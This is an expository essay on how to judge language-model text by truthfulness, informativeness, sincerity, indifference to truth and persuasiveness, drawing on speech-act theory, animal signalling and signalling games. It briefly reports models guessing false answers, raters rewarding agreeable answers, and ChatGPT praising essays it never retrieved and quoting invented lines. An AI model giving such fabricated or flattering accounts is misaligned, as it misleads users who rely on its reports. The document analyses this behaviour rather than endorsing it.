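# Criteria for assessing what language models do when they generate text

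## What a model's text can be compared with

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People use these programs to answer questions, summarise documents, write stories and argue cases. A reader can ask whether the resulting text is true, whether it is informative, whether the model believes it (in whatever sense a model has beliefs), whether the model's claims depend on its beliefs at all, and whether the text changes the reader's mind. Each question requires a criterion, which here means a rule for judging text by comparing it with something else. Each criterion uses a different comparison, so an answer can meet one and fail another, for example by being true but useless or false but very convincing.

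### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains how training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text, such as "The cat is on the", from a huge collection and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, start out random, so its early predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap between the prediction and the token that followed. It repeats this over billions of steps. To write, the trained model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

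In training, the correct prediction is always the word that the author of the text wrote, even if the author was mistaken. As Millière and Buckner put it, models trained this way have "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a model trained on error-free text should be expected to generate falsehoods. The proof uses the model to classify plausible sentences, some valid and some erroneous, by counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of errors in the text the model generates is then at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms. Those terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays are a good example, because each person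 has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern in the data helps with somebody whose birthday never came up. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after training on that text. A program could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would predict text very badly.

Developers then refine the model, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it towards answers that people rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. From these rankings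 the team trained a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a numerical score *r*, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had imitated the contractors.

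The formula contains no term for the state of the world, so truth affects it only as far as the raters notice it and care about it. The contractors had instructions to consider truthfulness, though during training they put helpfulness to the user first. The training still reduced fabrication. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Human ratings can also favour untrue answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that training against a reward model may favour answers that only sound plausible.

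Some newer training methods have correctness as their explicit goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, alongside RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and programming. An automatic checker, which might run the code or test the answer, typically awards 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. The method needs outputs that can be checked objectively, so it is little use for tasks such as giving advice on a dispute with a landlord. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats it as a complement to human ratings, not a replacement. Researchers have also proposed rewards that penalise false statements directly. Next-token prediction and RLHF, however, do not have correctness as their explicit goal.

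The training objective does not settle what a trained model can do, so it would also be wrong to conclude that a model trained on prediction can only produce plausible noise. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "Redescription Fallacy". One can describe a piano as a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. To find out what a trained model can do, somebody has to examine the model and its text.

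### What a speaker does with a sentence

Philosophers of language had drawn most of the necessary distinctions for human speakers decades earlier. Suppose someone beside a frozen pond calls to a skater, "The ice is thin." J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), would find three acts in that call. The *locutionary* act is saying the words with a particular meaning, which is that this ice is thin now. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, here probably warning the skater, although someone could use the same words to answer a question or object to a plan. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as alarming the skater or persuading her to come ashore.

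Warning and persuading are easy to confuse, but Austin offers a rough test for telling them apart. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that the ice is thin", but saying "I persuade you that the ice is thin" is not a way of persuading anybody, because persuasion depends on the effect on the listener. An utterance may fail to have its intended effect, or may have effects that nobody intended. These effects also have no bearing on whether what the speaker said about the ice is true.

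Philosophers now usually call the illocutionary act a speech act. Asserting is one, and it involves more than producing a true sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a person who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside. The words are true, but the person has asserted nothing. An assertion also expresses a belief, so a speaker who lacks the belief is insincere even if the sentence turns out to be true. Whether language models perform speech acts at all is disputed.

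*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) applies this to chatbots without taking a position on whether they have minds. A report that it is raining in London is true or false. One judges advice to seek therapy, which is neither, by whether it suits the listener's needs, and a promise by whether the promiser keeps it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that a "single evaluative yardstick" for everything a chatbot produces is unlikely to exist.

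In *Logic and Conversation*, H. P. Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation generally follow a *cooperative principle*, by which each contributes what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He set out this principle in more detail in four groups of maxims.

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
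- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, a remark can convey more than its words state. For example, someone who is asked how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank might reply that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. A listener will wonder why prison came up and may infer that the friend is liable to steal, though the reply doesn't say so. Checking only the literal words against the facts would miss this implication.

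Grice's maxim of quality combines truth, belief and evidence, but a speaker can meet some of these requirements without meeting all of them. Someone who believes, on good evidence, that the ice is thick may be wrong. The maxims can also conflict. Grice notes that a speaker may be unable to give as much information as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. For example, a speaker who knows only that a birthday falls in autumn has to choose between a vague answer and a made-up date. Grice wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were an efficient exchange of information, then called that purpose "too narrow" because people also talk to influence one another.

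### Five criteria

Five criteria cover the questions that a reader might put to a model's text.

| Criterion | What it compares the text with | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The world | A claim clear enough to check, and an independent record of the facts |
| Informativeness | The reader's uncertainty about the question at hand | The question, and how likely the reader found each answer before and after reading |
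| Sincerity | The model's belief | An estimate of that belief from a source other than the text under test |
| Indifference to truth | The pattern of claims and beliefs over many cases | A large set of claims, each paired with an estimate of the model's belief |
| Persuasiveness | The reader's attitude before and after | Measurements of readers' attitudes, beliefs or actions, ideally alongside a group that did not read the text |

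A small trial by Kalai and colleagues illustrates how much these comparisons differ. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Judging truthfulness only requires comparing the dates with a birth certificate, and all three are wrong. Informativeness depends on what the reader already knows. For a reader who doesn't know the birthday, "sometime in autumn" would have narrowed the possibilities to about a quarter of the year. "I don't know" would have made no false claim, but it would not have narrowed them at all.

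Sincerity is harder to assess, because the text must be compared with what the model believes. Here "belief" means what a model reports, or assigns high probability to, when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. The term leaves open whether models have minds. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it had no settled belief about this birthday for the text to match or contradict. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues decided that they could not infer a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, and conceded that their tests captured only a small part of it.

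A few wrong dates for one birthday are also not enough to establish that a model is indifferent to truth. A false claim may come from an honest mistake, a lie or indifference, and telling these apart requires comparing many claims on different subjects with what the model believes about each. The trial can't be used to assess persuasiveness either, because nobody measured what readers believed before and after seeing the answers. The effect would also depend on what the reader already knew, since a stranger might have accepted 3 July but someone who knew Kalai's birthday would not.

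### Measurement, standard and explanation

People use these criteria in three ways, and many arguments about language models go wrong by switching from one use to another. They may use a criterion to measure how a text scores, or as a standard of success that sets how a text should score for someone's purpose. They may also use it to explain the text, claiming that it came out as it did because something in the process that produced it was aiming at a good score.

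Suppose a thermometer hangs beside the pond. It reads minus four degrees, and the air is at minus four degrees, so by measurement the reading is accurate. The skater who checks it each morning also has a standard for it. She would consider a thermometer that was ten degrees out a bad one and throw it away. Neither fact makes it true that the thermometer is trying to inform anyone. The liquid in the tube shrinks in the cold whether or not anyone comes to the pond. The aim of giving correct readings belongs to the manufacturer, who marked the scale accordingly.

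A high truthfulness score does not show that a model is trying to inform its readers, and a large shift in readers' opinions does not show that it is trying to persuade them. Such inferences are unsafe even for people. Austin points out that one person may deter another without meaning to, just by mentioning what the consequences of a plan would be. General facts about a kind of speech act also don't establish what a speaker is trying to do with a particular utterance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that assertion characteristically aims to produce belief, as wings characteristically serve for flight, but some speakers assert things without hoping to convince anyone, just as some winged animals don't fly.

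The standard used to evaluate InstructGPT does not explain how the model was trained. The contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the team really cared about. Someone who saw only the improved truthfulness scores might easily suppose that truthfulness had been the main goal of training.

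A measurement of a model's text can become part of the explanation for that text once developers train or select models by it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has happened with ordinary accuracy tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a random guess earns an expected 1/365 of a point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess, so the tests help explain some of the models' false answers. To support this kind of explanation, a researcher needs evidence about how the text was produced, such as what the training rewarded, or how the output changes when the researcher alters the facts, the model's belief or the reader's opinion and holds everything else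 fixed.

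## Whether language is for informing or for influencing

Whether a text succeeds depends partly on what it is for. One common view is that language exists to pass on information, so a good text leaves its reader better informed. Another is that language exists to influence people, so a good text gets them to think or act as its author wants. Biologists trying to explain why animals call, sing and display have argued over the same two views since the 1970s. Their debate has produced fairly exact definitions of both ideas, and related work in game theory shows when one party benefits from continuing to listen to another.

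### Two accounts of animal signals

The informing account has long been the standard one in ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In *Introduction*, a primer on the debate, Stegmann (2013) explains that on this account a signal is a behaviour or structure that evolved because it conveys information to other animals. Ethologists distinguish signals from cues, which are informative but evolved for some other reason. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to warn other animals that the snake is venomous, which makes it a signal. But warm snakes, which are more agile and so more dangerous, also rattle faster than cold ones, and California ground squirrels become more watchful when they hear a warm snake. The speed of the rattle is a cue because it informs squirrels of the snake's temperature but didn't evolve to do so.

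The best-known evidence for the informing account comes from vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980 Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recordings of these calls to wild vervets when no predator was present. The monkeys still ran into trees after leopard calls, took cover after eagle calls, and stood up to look around after snake calls.

Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth later tested whether listeners respond only to the sound of a call. They played either leopard alarm calls or eagle alarm calls to female Diana monkeys. After five minutes, when the females had largely stopped responding, they played the shrieks of an eagle. Females that had heard leopard calls started calling again, but those that had heard eagle calls did not, even though an eagle's shriek and a monkey's eagle call sound quite different. The second group seems to have treated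 both sounds as evidence that an eagle was near.

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs challenged the informing account in 1978. Natural selection favours traits that benefit their owner, and giving away accurate information can harm an animal. Scarantino (2013), in *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*, gives the example of an unhealthy male bird looking for a mate. A call that revealed his poor health would put females off, but one that sounded like a healthy male's might attract a mate. Dawkins and Krebs concluded that signals evolve because they get other animals to do things that benefit the signaller. A male cricket could in principle roll a female to his burrow, but it takes less effort to sing and let her walk there. Signals only have to benefit the signaller on average, so an alarm call is still a signal even when it gets the caller eaten.

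Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010), in *Redefining animal signaling*, went further and removed information from the definition of a signal. They argued that researchers who say signals carry information rarely define the word, so no one can test whether a given call carries any. Some researchers appeal to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, but Shannon's measure concerns how far one event reduces uncertainty about another, and he and Warren Weaver warned readers not to confuse it with meaning. They also objected that talk of animals "encoding" and "decoding" messages implies that caller and listener once cooperated to develop a code, when biologists ought to consider how signalling helps or harms each of them separately. They therefore defined signalling as the use of specialised behaviour or body features to influence what another individual does, now or later, whether that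 individual gains or loses by it.

Their best example is the túngara frog. Males attract females with a whine, to which they sometimes add a short "chuck". The chuck makes the call much more attractive, and its strongest frequency matches the range to which one organ in the female's inner ear is most sensitive. Females of related species also prefer calls with chucks, even when their own males never make them, so the preference probably came first and males evolved a sound that exploited it. Explaining why the chuck works requires knowing about the female's ear, and it may not matter whether she learns anything about the male from it.

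A definition this broad has some odd consequences, which Owren and colleagues accept. If hitting evolved partly to change how others behave, then one monkey hitting another counts as a signal.

### A better concept of information

In a 2009 paper, the same three researchers had called the question of what information animal signals convey "ill-posed". Scarantino (2010), in *Animal communication between information and influence*, replied that they were right about the loose use of the word "information" but wrong to give it up. He argued that biologists needed a better concept of information, and he found one in a distinction of Grice's. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if somebody rings by mistake when it is empty. Smoke, however, means fire only as long as the two reliably go together. Scarantino calls the relation between smoke and fire natural information. An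 animal call can carry natural information without a grammar, a code or any thought about what listeners know, so most of the objections to treating calls like sentences don't apply.

His 2013 chapter makes the idea exact. A signal X carries information about a state of affairs Y if and only if it changes the probability of Y:

P(Y given X) ≠ P(Y)

One simple measure of how much information a signal carries is how much it changes the receiver's estimate of the probability that something is true. If a female bird thinks there is a 50% chance that a male is healthy, and his call raises that to 90%, the call carries 0.4 units of information by this measure.

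Scarantino combines the two accounts. He defines a signal as something specialised for influencing receivers *by* carrying information to them, that is, by changing probabilities that matter to their decisions. A push is not a signal under this definition, because it works mechanically. A deceptive lure, such as the worm-like growth that an anglerfish dangles in front of its prey, does count as a signal. Most worm-like things in the sea are worms, so seeing one raises the probability that a worm is there.

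The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. Owren and colleagues do not object to Shannon's measure when researchers use it as Shannon did, and they accept that many signals have evolved to correlate reliably with something else. The two sides still disagree about sounds that influence listeners purely by stimulating the ear, without changing any relevant probability. Owren and colleagues count these as signals and Scarantino does not, which is partly a dispute about the word "signal". How long such influence can last is a factual question that some arithmetic helps to answer.

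### An alarm call in numbers

Suppose that a predator is nearby on 10% of occasions. Monkeys give an alarm call on 80% of the occasions when there is a predator and on 5% of those when there isn't. Out of 1,000 occasions, then, 100 involve a predator and 80 of those bring a call. The other 900 bring 45 false calls. A monkey that hears a call can work out the chance of a predator with Bayes' theorem:

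P(predator given call) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

The call raises the probability from 10% to 64%. Silence is also informative, because it lowers the probability to about 2%. The probability a receiver assigns after a signal also depends on the one it assigned before. Stegmann uses the same two rates in an example about red deer, in which strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5%. A stag that initially gives his rival a 50% chance of being strong becomes 94% sure of it after hearing frequent roars.

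Some birds give false alarms to scare competitors away from food. If enough monkeys did the same, they might also call on 80% of the occasions when there was no predator. The 1,000 occasions would then bring 800 calls, of which only 80 were true. The probability of a predator after a call would be 10%, the same as before the call.

Whether a monkey benefits from responding to a call depends on how much it would lose by fleeing and by staying. Suppose a monkey loses one unit of feeding when it flees and always escapes, but loses five units on average when it fails to flee from a predator. The table compares a monkey that flees at every call with one that ignores every call, over 1,000 occasions.

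| False calls, as a share of predator-free occasions | Chance of a predator after a call | Cost of fleeing at every call | Cost of ignoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 225 | 500 |
| 35% | 20% | 495 | 500 |
| 80% | 10% | 900 | 500 |

When false calls reach 80%, monkeys do better by ignoring the call. If predators were dangerous enough, monkeys might do better still by always fleeing, but then the call still wouldn't affect what they do.

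In the 35% row, about four calls in five are false, yet a listener still does slightly better by fleeing at every call than by ignoring them. The more dangerous the predator, the more false alarms a listener should tolerate, as long as fleeing without a call isn't worthwhile. So the argument shows only that signals must be informative enough to make responding worthwhile, not that most of them must be honest.

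When receivers do better by ignoring a signal, selection favours those that ignore it. Signallers then gain nothing by signalling, and the signal eventually disappears. Stegmann reports that critics of the influencing account consider this a serious objection, since signals are everywhere. Defenders reply that receivers can't always evolve resistance. An animal that needs its hearing to detect predators can't become deaf to a sound that a suitor exploits, and when receivers overcome one weakness, signallers may find another. This reply explains how some exploitation can persist, but it explains the monkeys' behaviour less well, because a monkey has to choose between a tree and a bush, and a sound that merely startled it would not indicate which to choose.

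In 1984, Dawkins and Krebs gave receivers a larger role in their account. They called receivers "mind-readers", meaning animals that use statistical regularities to predict what others will do next. They expected signals to be as quiet as "conspiratorial whispers" when sender and receiver want the same thing, because the receiver is already keen to listen, and to be loud and repetitive, like advertising, when their interests conflict.

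### How much common interest communication needs

The monkeys' alarm call deteriorated because callers began to benefit when listeners fled and lost food. Game theorists study such conflicts with signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes them, a sender knows the state of the world but can only send signals, while a receiver sees only the signals but can act. The state and the act together determine what each gains. The two are in a Nash equilibrium when neither could do better if only its own rule changed. Their rules can adjust through evolution, learning or deliberate choice, so the model applies to people too.

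According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, if the sender and receiver of a message want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one's gain is always the other's loss, no equilibrium leaves either of them better off than if the sender had sent random messages.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the interests of a sender and a receiver only partly align, in equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. Suppose a mechanic knows how worn a car's brakes are, on a scale from 0 to 100 with all levels equally likely, and the owner decides how much to spend on them. The owner wants to spend an amount equal to the wear, and the mechanic always wants her to spend 10 more. The mechanic can't credibly report exact figures, because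 if the owner trusted them the mechanic would add 10 each time, and she would learn to discount them.

A less precise report can still be credible. Suppose the mechanic says "lightly worn" for anything below 30 and "badly worn" for anything above. The owner then spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. When the wear is exactly 30, the mechanic wants her to spend 40, which is 25 away from either amount, so he is indifferent between the two reports. When the wear is lower he prefers that she spend 15, and when it is higher he prefers 65, so he does best by reporting truthfully in both cases. The owner still learns something, though less than the mechanic knows. If he wanted her to spend 25 more than she needed, even this two-way report would not be credible, and she would do best to ignore him.

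In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) looked at a much wider range of conflicts. They had a computer generate games with three equally likely states, three possible acts and random payoffs, and sampled 1,500 games at each level of common interest. They measured common interest by comparing how the two players ranked the acts in each state, with a score of 1 if the rankings always matched and 0 if they were always reversed. As common interest increased, a steadily larger share of games had at least one equilibrium in which receivers used informative signals.

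A small number of games had such an equilibrium even at zero. In one that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed, a compromise act in the first state gives each player 5. The receiver could get 6 from another act, which would leave the sender with nothing. But the sender sometimes uses the same signal in the second state, where that other act would give the receiver nothing, so the signal's ambiguity keeps the receiver choosing the compromise. This doesn't contradict the result for pure conflict, because both players do quite well from the compromise even though their rankings are opposed. The arrangement is also fragile, because the receiver could switch to a rule that ignores the signals and lose nothing.

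Lasting influence therefore usually requires some information, and the amount a speaker can convey tends to fall as their interests diverge from the receiver's. But this depends on receivers getting feedback. People soon learn to sleep through a car alarm that goes off every night, because they can look out of the window and see that nobody is breaking in. A car owner, however, may never find out how worn her brakes were, and someone who reads the wrong birthday for a stranger may never learn the right one. When readers can't check what they are told, a speaker may keep influencing them for a long time without informing them.

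### Greetings, jokes and stories

An account of animal signals doesn't settle what human language is for, so Owren and colleagues limit their argument to other animals. Young vervets give recognisable alarm calls before they know how to respond to them, and there is little evidence that nonhuman primates call to inform anyone. People, however, routinely take account of what their listeners know. They can also intend one sentence to inform and the next to influence, whatever language first evolved for.

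Writers on language models emphasize different functions of language. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call influencing other people's beliefs one of the primary functions of language. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, draws on functional linguistics and says people use language to request and offer both information and action. For example, "When does the train leave?" requests information and "At six" offers it, while "Hold the door" requests an action and "I'll take your bag" offers one.

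Informing someone can be a way of influencing them. Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. One type, rational persuasion, relies openly on reasons and evidence. A doctor who persuades a patient to take a drug by going through the trial results both informs and influences the patient.

Greetings, jokes and stories don't fit either account well. Neighbours who say "Good morning" every day aren't describing the morning or trying to get each other to do much. Someone who tells a joke about a horse in a bar isn't reporting on a horse, and will be satisfied with a laugh. A child may ask for a bedtime story she already knows by heart. Sharoff points out that in public debate, a personal story can also connect an abstract policy with someone's experience of it.

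Both accounts cover these cases only if we stretch them to include nearly everything people say. A greeting makes it slightly more likely that the neighbour is still on friendly terms, which is information by Scarantino's definition, and laughing is a change in behaviour. But almost any remark changes some probability and has some effect on whoever hears it, so accounts this broad do not help anyone tell a good joke from a bad one.

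### What each criterion presupposes

If neither account covers all of language, it matters whether an evaluator has to accept one of them to use a criterion. One test is whether someone who holds the opposite view could use the criterion in the same way. Suppose a town council asks a chatbot for a notice to put up beside a frozen pond, and the chatbot writes, "The ice is two centimetres thick. Four people fell through it last winter."

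Checking whether the council's notice about the pond is true takes a drill, a ruler and last winter's rescue records. Someone who thinks language is for influencing can make the same check, and will often need to, since no one can identify a deceptive alarm without knowing whether there was a predator. But an evaluator who says the notice *fails* because the ice is in fact ten centimetres thick has assumed that its purpose was to inform skaters. If the council only wanted to keep people off the pond, it might consider the false notice a success. It might also insist on true notices simply because lying to residents is wrong. Truthfulness would then limit how the council may pursue its purpose, for an ethical reason that doesn't depend on what language is for.

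To measure informativeness, an evaluator might ask how much the notice reduces skaters' uncertainty about whether the ice will bear an adult. Owren and colleagues could accept this measurement, because it uses information in the statistical sense they allow. Choosing the question takes some judgement about what is worth knowing, but it doesn't commit the evaluator to the view that the notice exists to answer it. The evaluator takes on that commitment by treating a higher score as better. By that standard, a table of ice thickness for every part of the pond might well be better than the notice, and "Good morning" would rank among the worst things to say.

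A sincerity test needs an estimate of what the model believes about the ice, which is equally hard to get on either account of language. Sincerity is a sensible standard when readers take a text as the writer's own word. A student who argues an assigned side in a school debate does nothing wrong if she doesn't believe it. Requiring the pond notice to be sincere assumes that skaters rely on it as testimony, which is close to the informing account. It isn't quite the same, because people also want apologies to be sincere, and they don't usually want apologies for the information.

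A model is indifferent to truth when its claims don't depend on what it believes. A simple parallel is an alarm call that comes on 80% of occasions whether or not there is a predator, though the call is independent of the predator rather than of a belief. Finding indifference in a model's claims doesn't establish that anything has gone wrong. A novel would show it too, since what the characters claim needn't depend on what the novelist believes. Calling it a fault in the council's notices assumes that the notices should inform. If their only purpose were to influence people, we would expect indifference, because the writer would use whatever worked.

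People who think language is for informing can also measure persuasiveness. Skaters who learn that the ice is thin may well change their plans, and the score doesn't show why they changed them. An evaluator who counts a bigger change as a better result, however, has taken influence to be the purpose. Other evaluators may want a low score. Jones and Bergen review research on persuasion by language models partly because of the risk of fraud and political manipulation, and a regulator with the same concern might use a persuasion test to decide which models to keep out of an election campaign.

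In each case, using the criterion as a standard of success commits evaluators to a view of what language is for, but only in the texts they judge by that standard. A council that judges its notice to skaters by how well it informs them hasn't said that all language is for informing, and can judge the joke in its next newsletter by whether anyone laughs. Evaluators need a general account of language only when they apply one standard to everything a model writes, for instance by ranking chatbots on the truthfulness of their answers, poems and wedding speeches combined.

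## Whether a model performs speech acts at all

If a council's chatbot writes "The ice is two centimetres thick" for a notice beside a pond, someone seems to have told skaters something. Some philosophers deny that the chatbot has told anybody anything, and others deny that its sentence even has a meaning. The dispute matters to evaluators because their criteria have different requirements. A text must make a claim to be truthful, and its producer must also have beliefs for it to be sincere, but it needs only readers to be persuasive.

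### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. They then extend the point to all words. The word "boot" stands for footwear by convention, and in Britain it can also stand for the luggage space of a car, so the speaker's intentions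 have to settle which convention she is following. They can do so without her thinking about conventions, as long as she has a concept that goes with the word and a thought containing this concept leads her to speak.

The second premise depends on how models process text. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it acquires would be about which tokens tend to follow which. Developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans. They first convert the data into numbers, and the network gets no indication of which kind of data the numbers represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a model gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the text is about mammals or cricket.

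That is true only of the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) that the model then recalculates its representation of each word from the words around it. During training, the representations of "racket" when it appears near "tennis" and "serve" become more distinct from those when it appears near "din" and "banging", because separating them improves the predictions. A trained model therefore has internal representations that distinguish the two senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that a difference between two lists of numbers isn't a thought about an animal, but their case would then depend on whether anything connects the numbers to bats.

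Many philosophers think that other people can supply this connection. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that models pick up names from their training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, then, a speaker must intend to use the name as others do.

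Another reply is that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. If a model moves from "A and B" to "A", and from "A" together with "B" to "A and B", then perhaps it means *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without expressing any thought. The pattern gives "and" its meaning only if A and B already stand for claims.

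Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably have no intention to communicate, because training scores particular texts and isn't guaranteed to favour one message over another. But they deny that meaning requires such an intention. In one of their examples, from 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved and quoted lines she had never written. Critics who call these replies false are treating them as meaningful. This doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who can say that readers supply the meaning themselves and then judge it false.

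Human slips are better evidence. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. The word "rats" kept its usual meaning even though she never intended to use it. Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the instruction.

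Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that produced the text selected that word and the word has the right history of use. A wave that happens to leave the letters "Spain" in the sand selects no word. They also argue that rules of language, not intentions, settle what pronouns refer to. For example, people find the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd. They hear "her" as a botched reference to Reagan, even when they know the speaker meant Thatcher.

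These cases are strong evidence that a word doesn't always mean what its speaker intends on that occasion, but weaker evidence that intentions are unnecessary, because the doctor and the quiz contestant normally do mean things by their words. A photocopier is a closer comparison, since it never means anything by the words it prints. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the machine preserves the original text, but a model writes new text. They ask us to imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would plausibly end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, which they take to show that the outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier there would produce the same copies as ours, and the copies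 would mean whatever the originals meant in that community. Insensitivity to meaning therefore doesn't make a text meaningless, and Stone and Stojnić seem to have the better case.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's sentences are neither true nor false. Evaluators can check only the meaning that readers give them, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might with an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence. They also tend to choose the interpretation likely to teach them the most. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat is a mammal", they take "bat" to mean the animal, partly because the other reading is obviously false. An evaluator who chose interpretations this way would make ambiguous answers look more truthful than they are, so she would have to settle on an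 interpretation before checking the facts.

Informativeness and persuasiveness would still apply even if the outputs had no meaning, because a text could correlate with the facts, as smoke does with fire, and could change readers' minds. Sincerity and indifference to truth would not apply, because there would be no claims to compare with the model's beliefs. If Stone and Stojnić are right, truthfulness applies to the sentences directly. On their view, whether sincerity applies remains an open question, because they separate what a sentence means from whether the chatbot has asserted it.

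### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, grants that models have many beliefs but concludes that they never inform or persuade anyone. He asks whether models act for reasons, as a person does when she answers a question because she wants to help and believes her answer is correct.

He begins with a deliberately generous theory of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what something will do from physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this theory, if the last method gives us many reliable predictions that we couldn't practically get from the other two, the thing really has those beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. Dennett adds that we should attribute no more than the predictions need. A thermostat might count as believing that something is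 too high, but not that the room is too hot, because it can't tell rooms from anything else.

Frankish then tried this on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no, and it also said the bride was in Berdychiv. When he asked where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it again answered Berdychiv. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these answers only by supposing that the model believed Balzac was married there. The evidence is limited, because the model answered Paris in another trial.

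Beliefs alone don't explain action, so Frankish next looks for a desire. Dennett's method is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and warn one another because they are social animals who depend on cooperation. A language model doesn't have to feed itself or reproduce, and it gains nothing by warning anyone, so Frankish sees no reason to attribute to it any desire to communicate. This leaves him with a puzzle, because we can best predict the model's sentences by treating it as an agent, yet it seems to have no reason to produce them.

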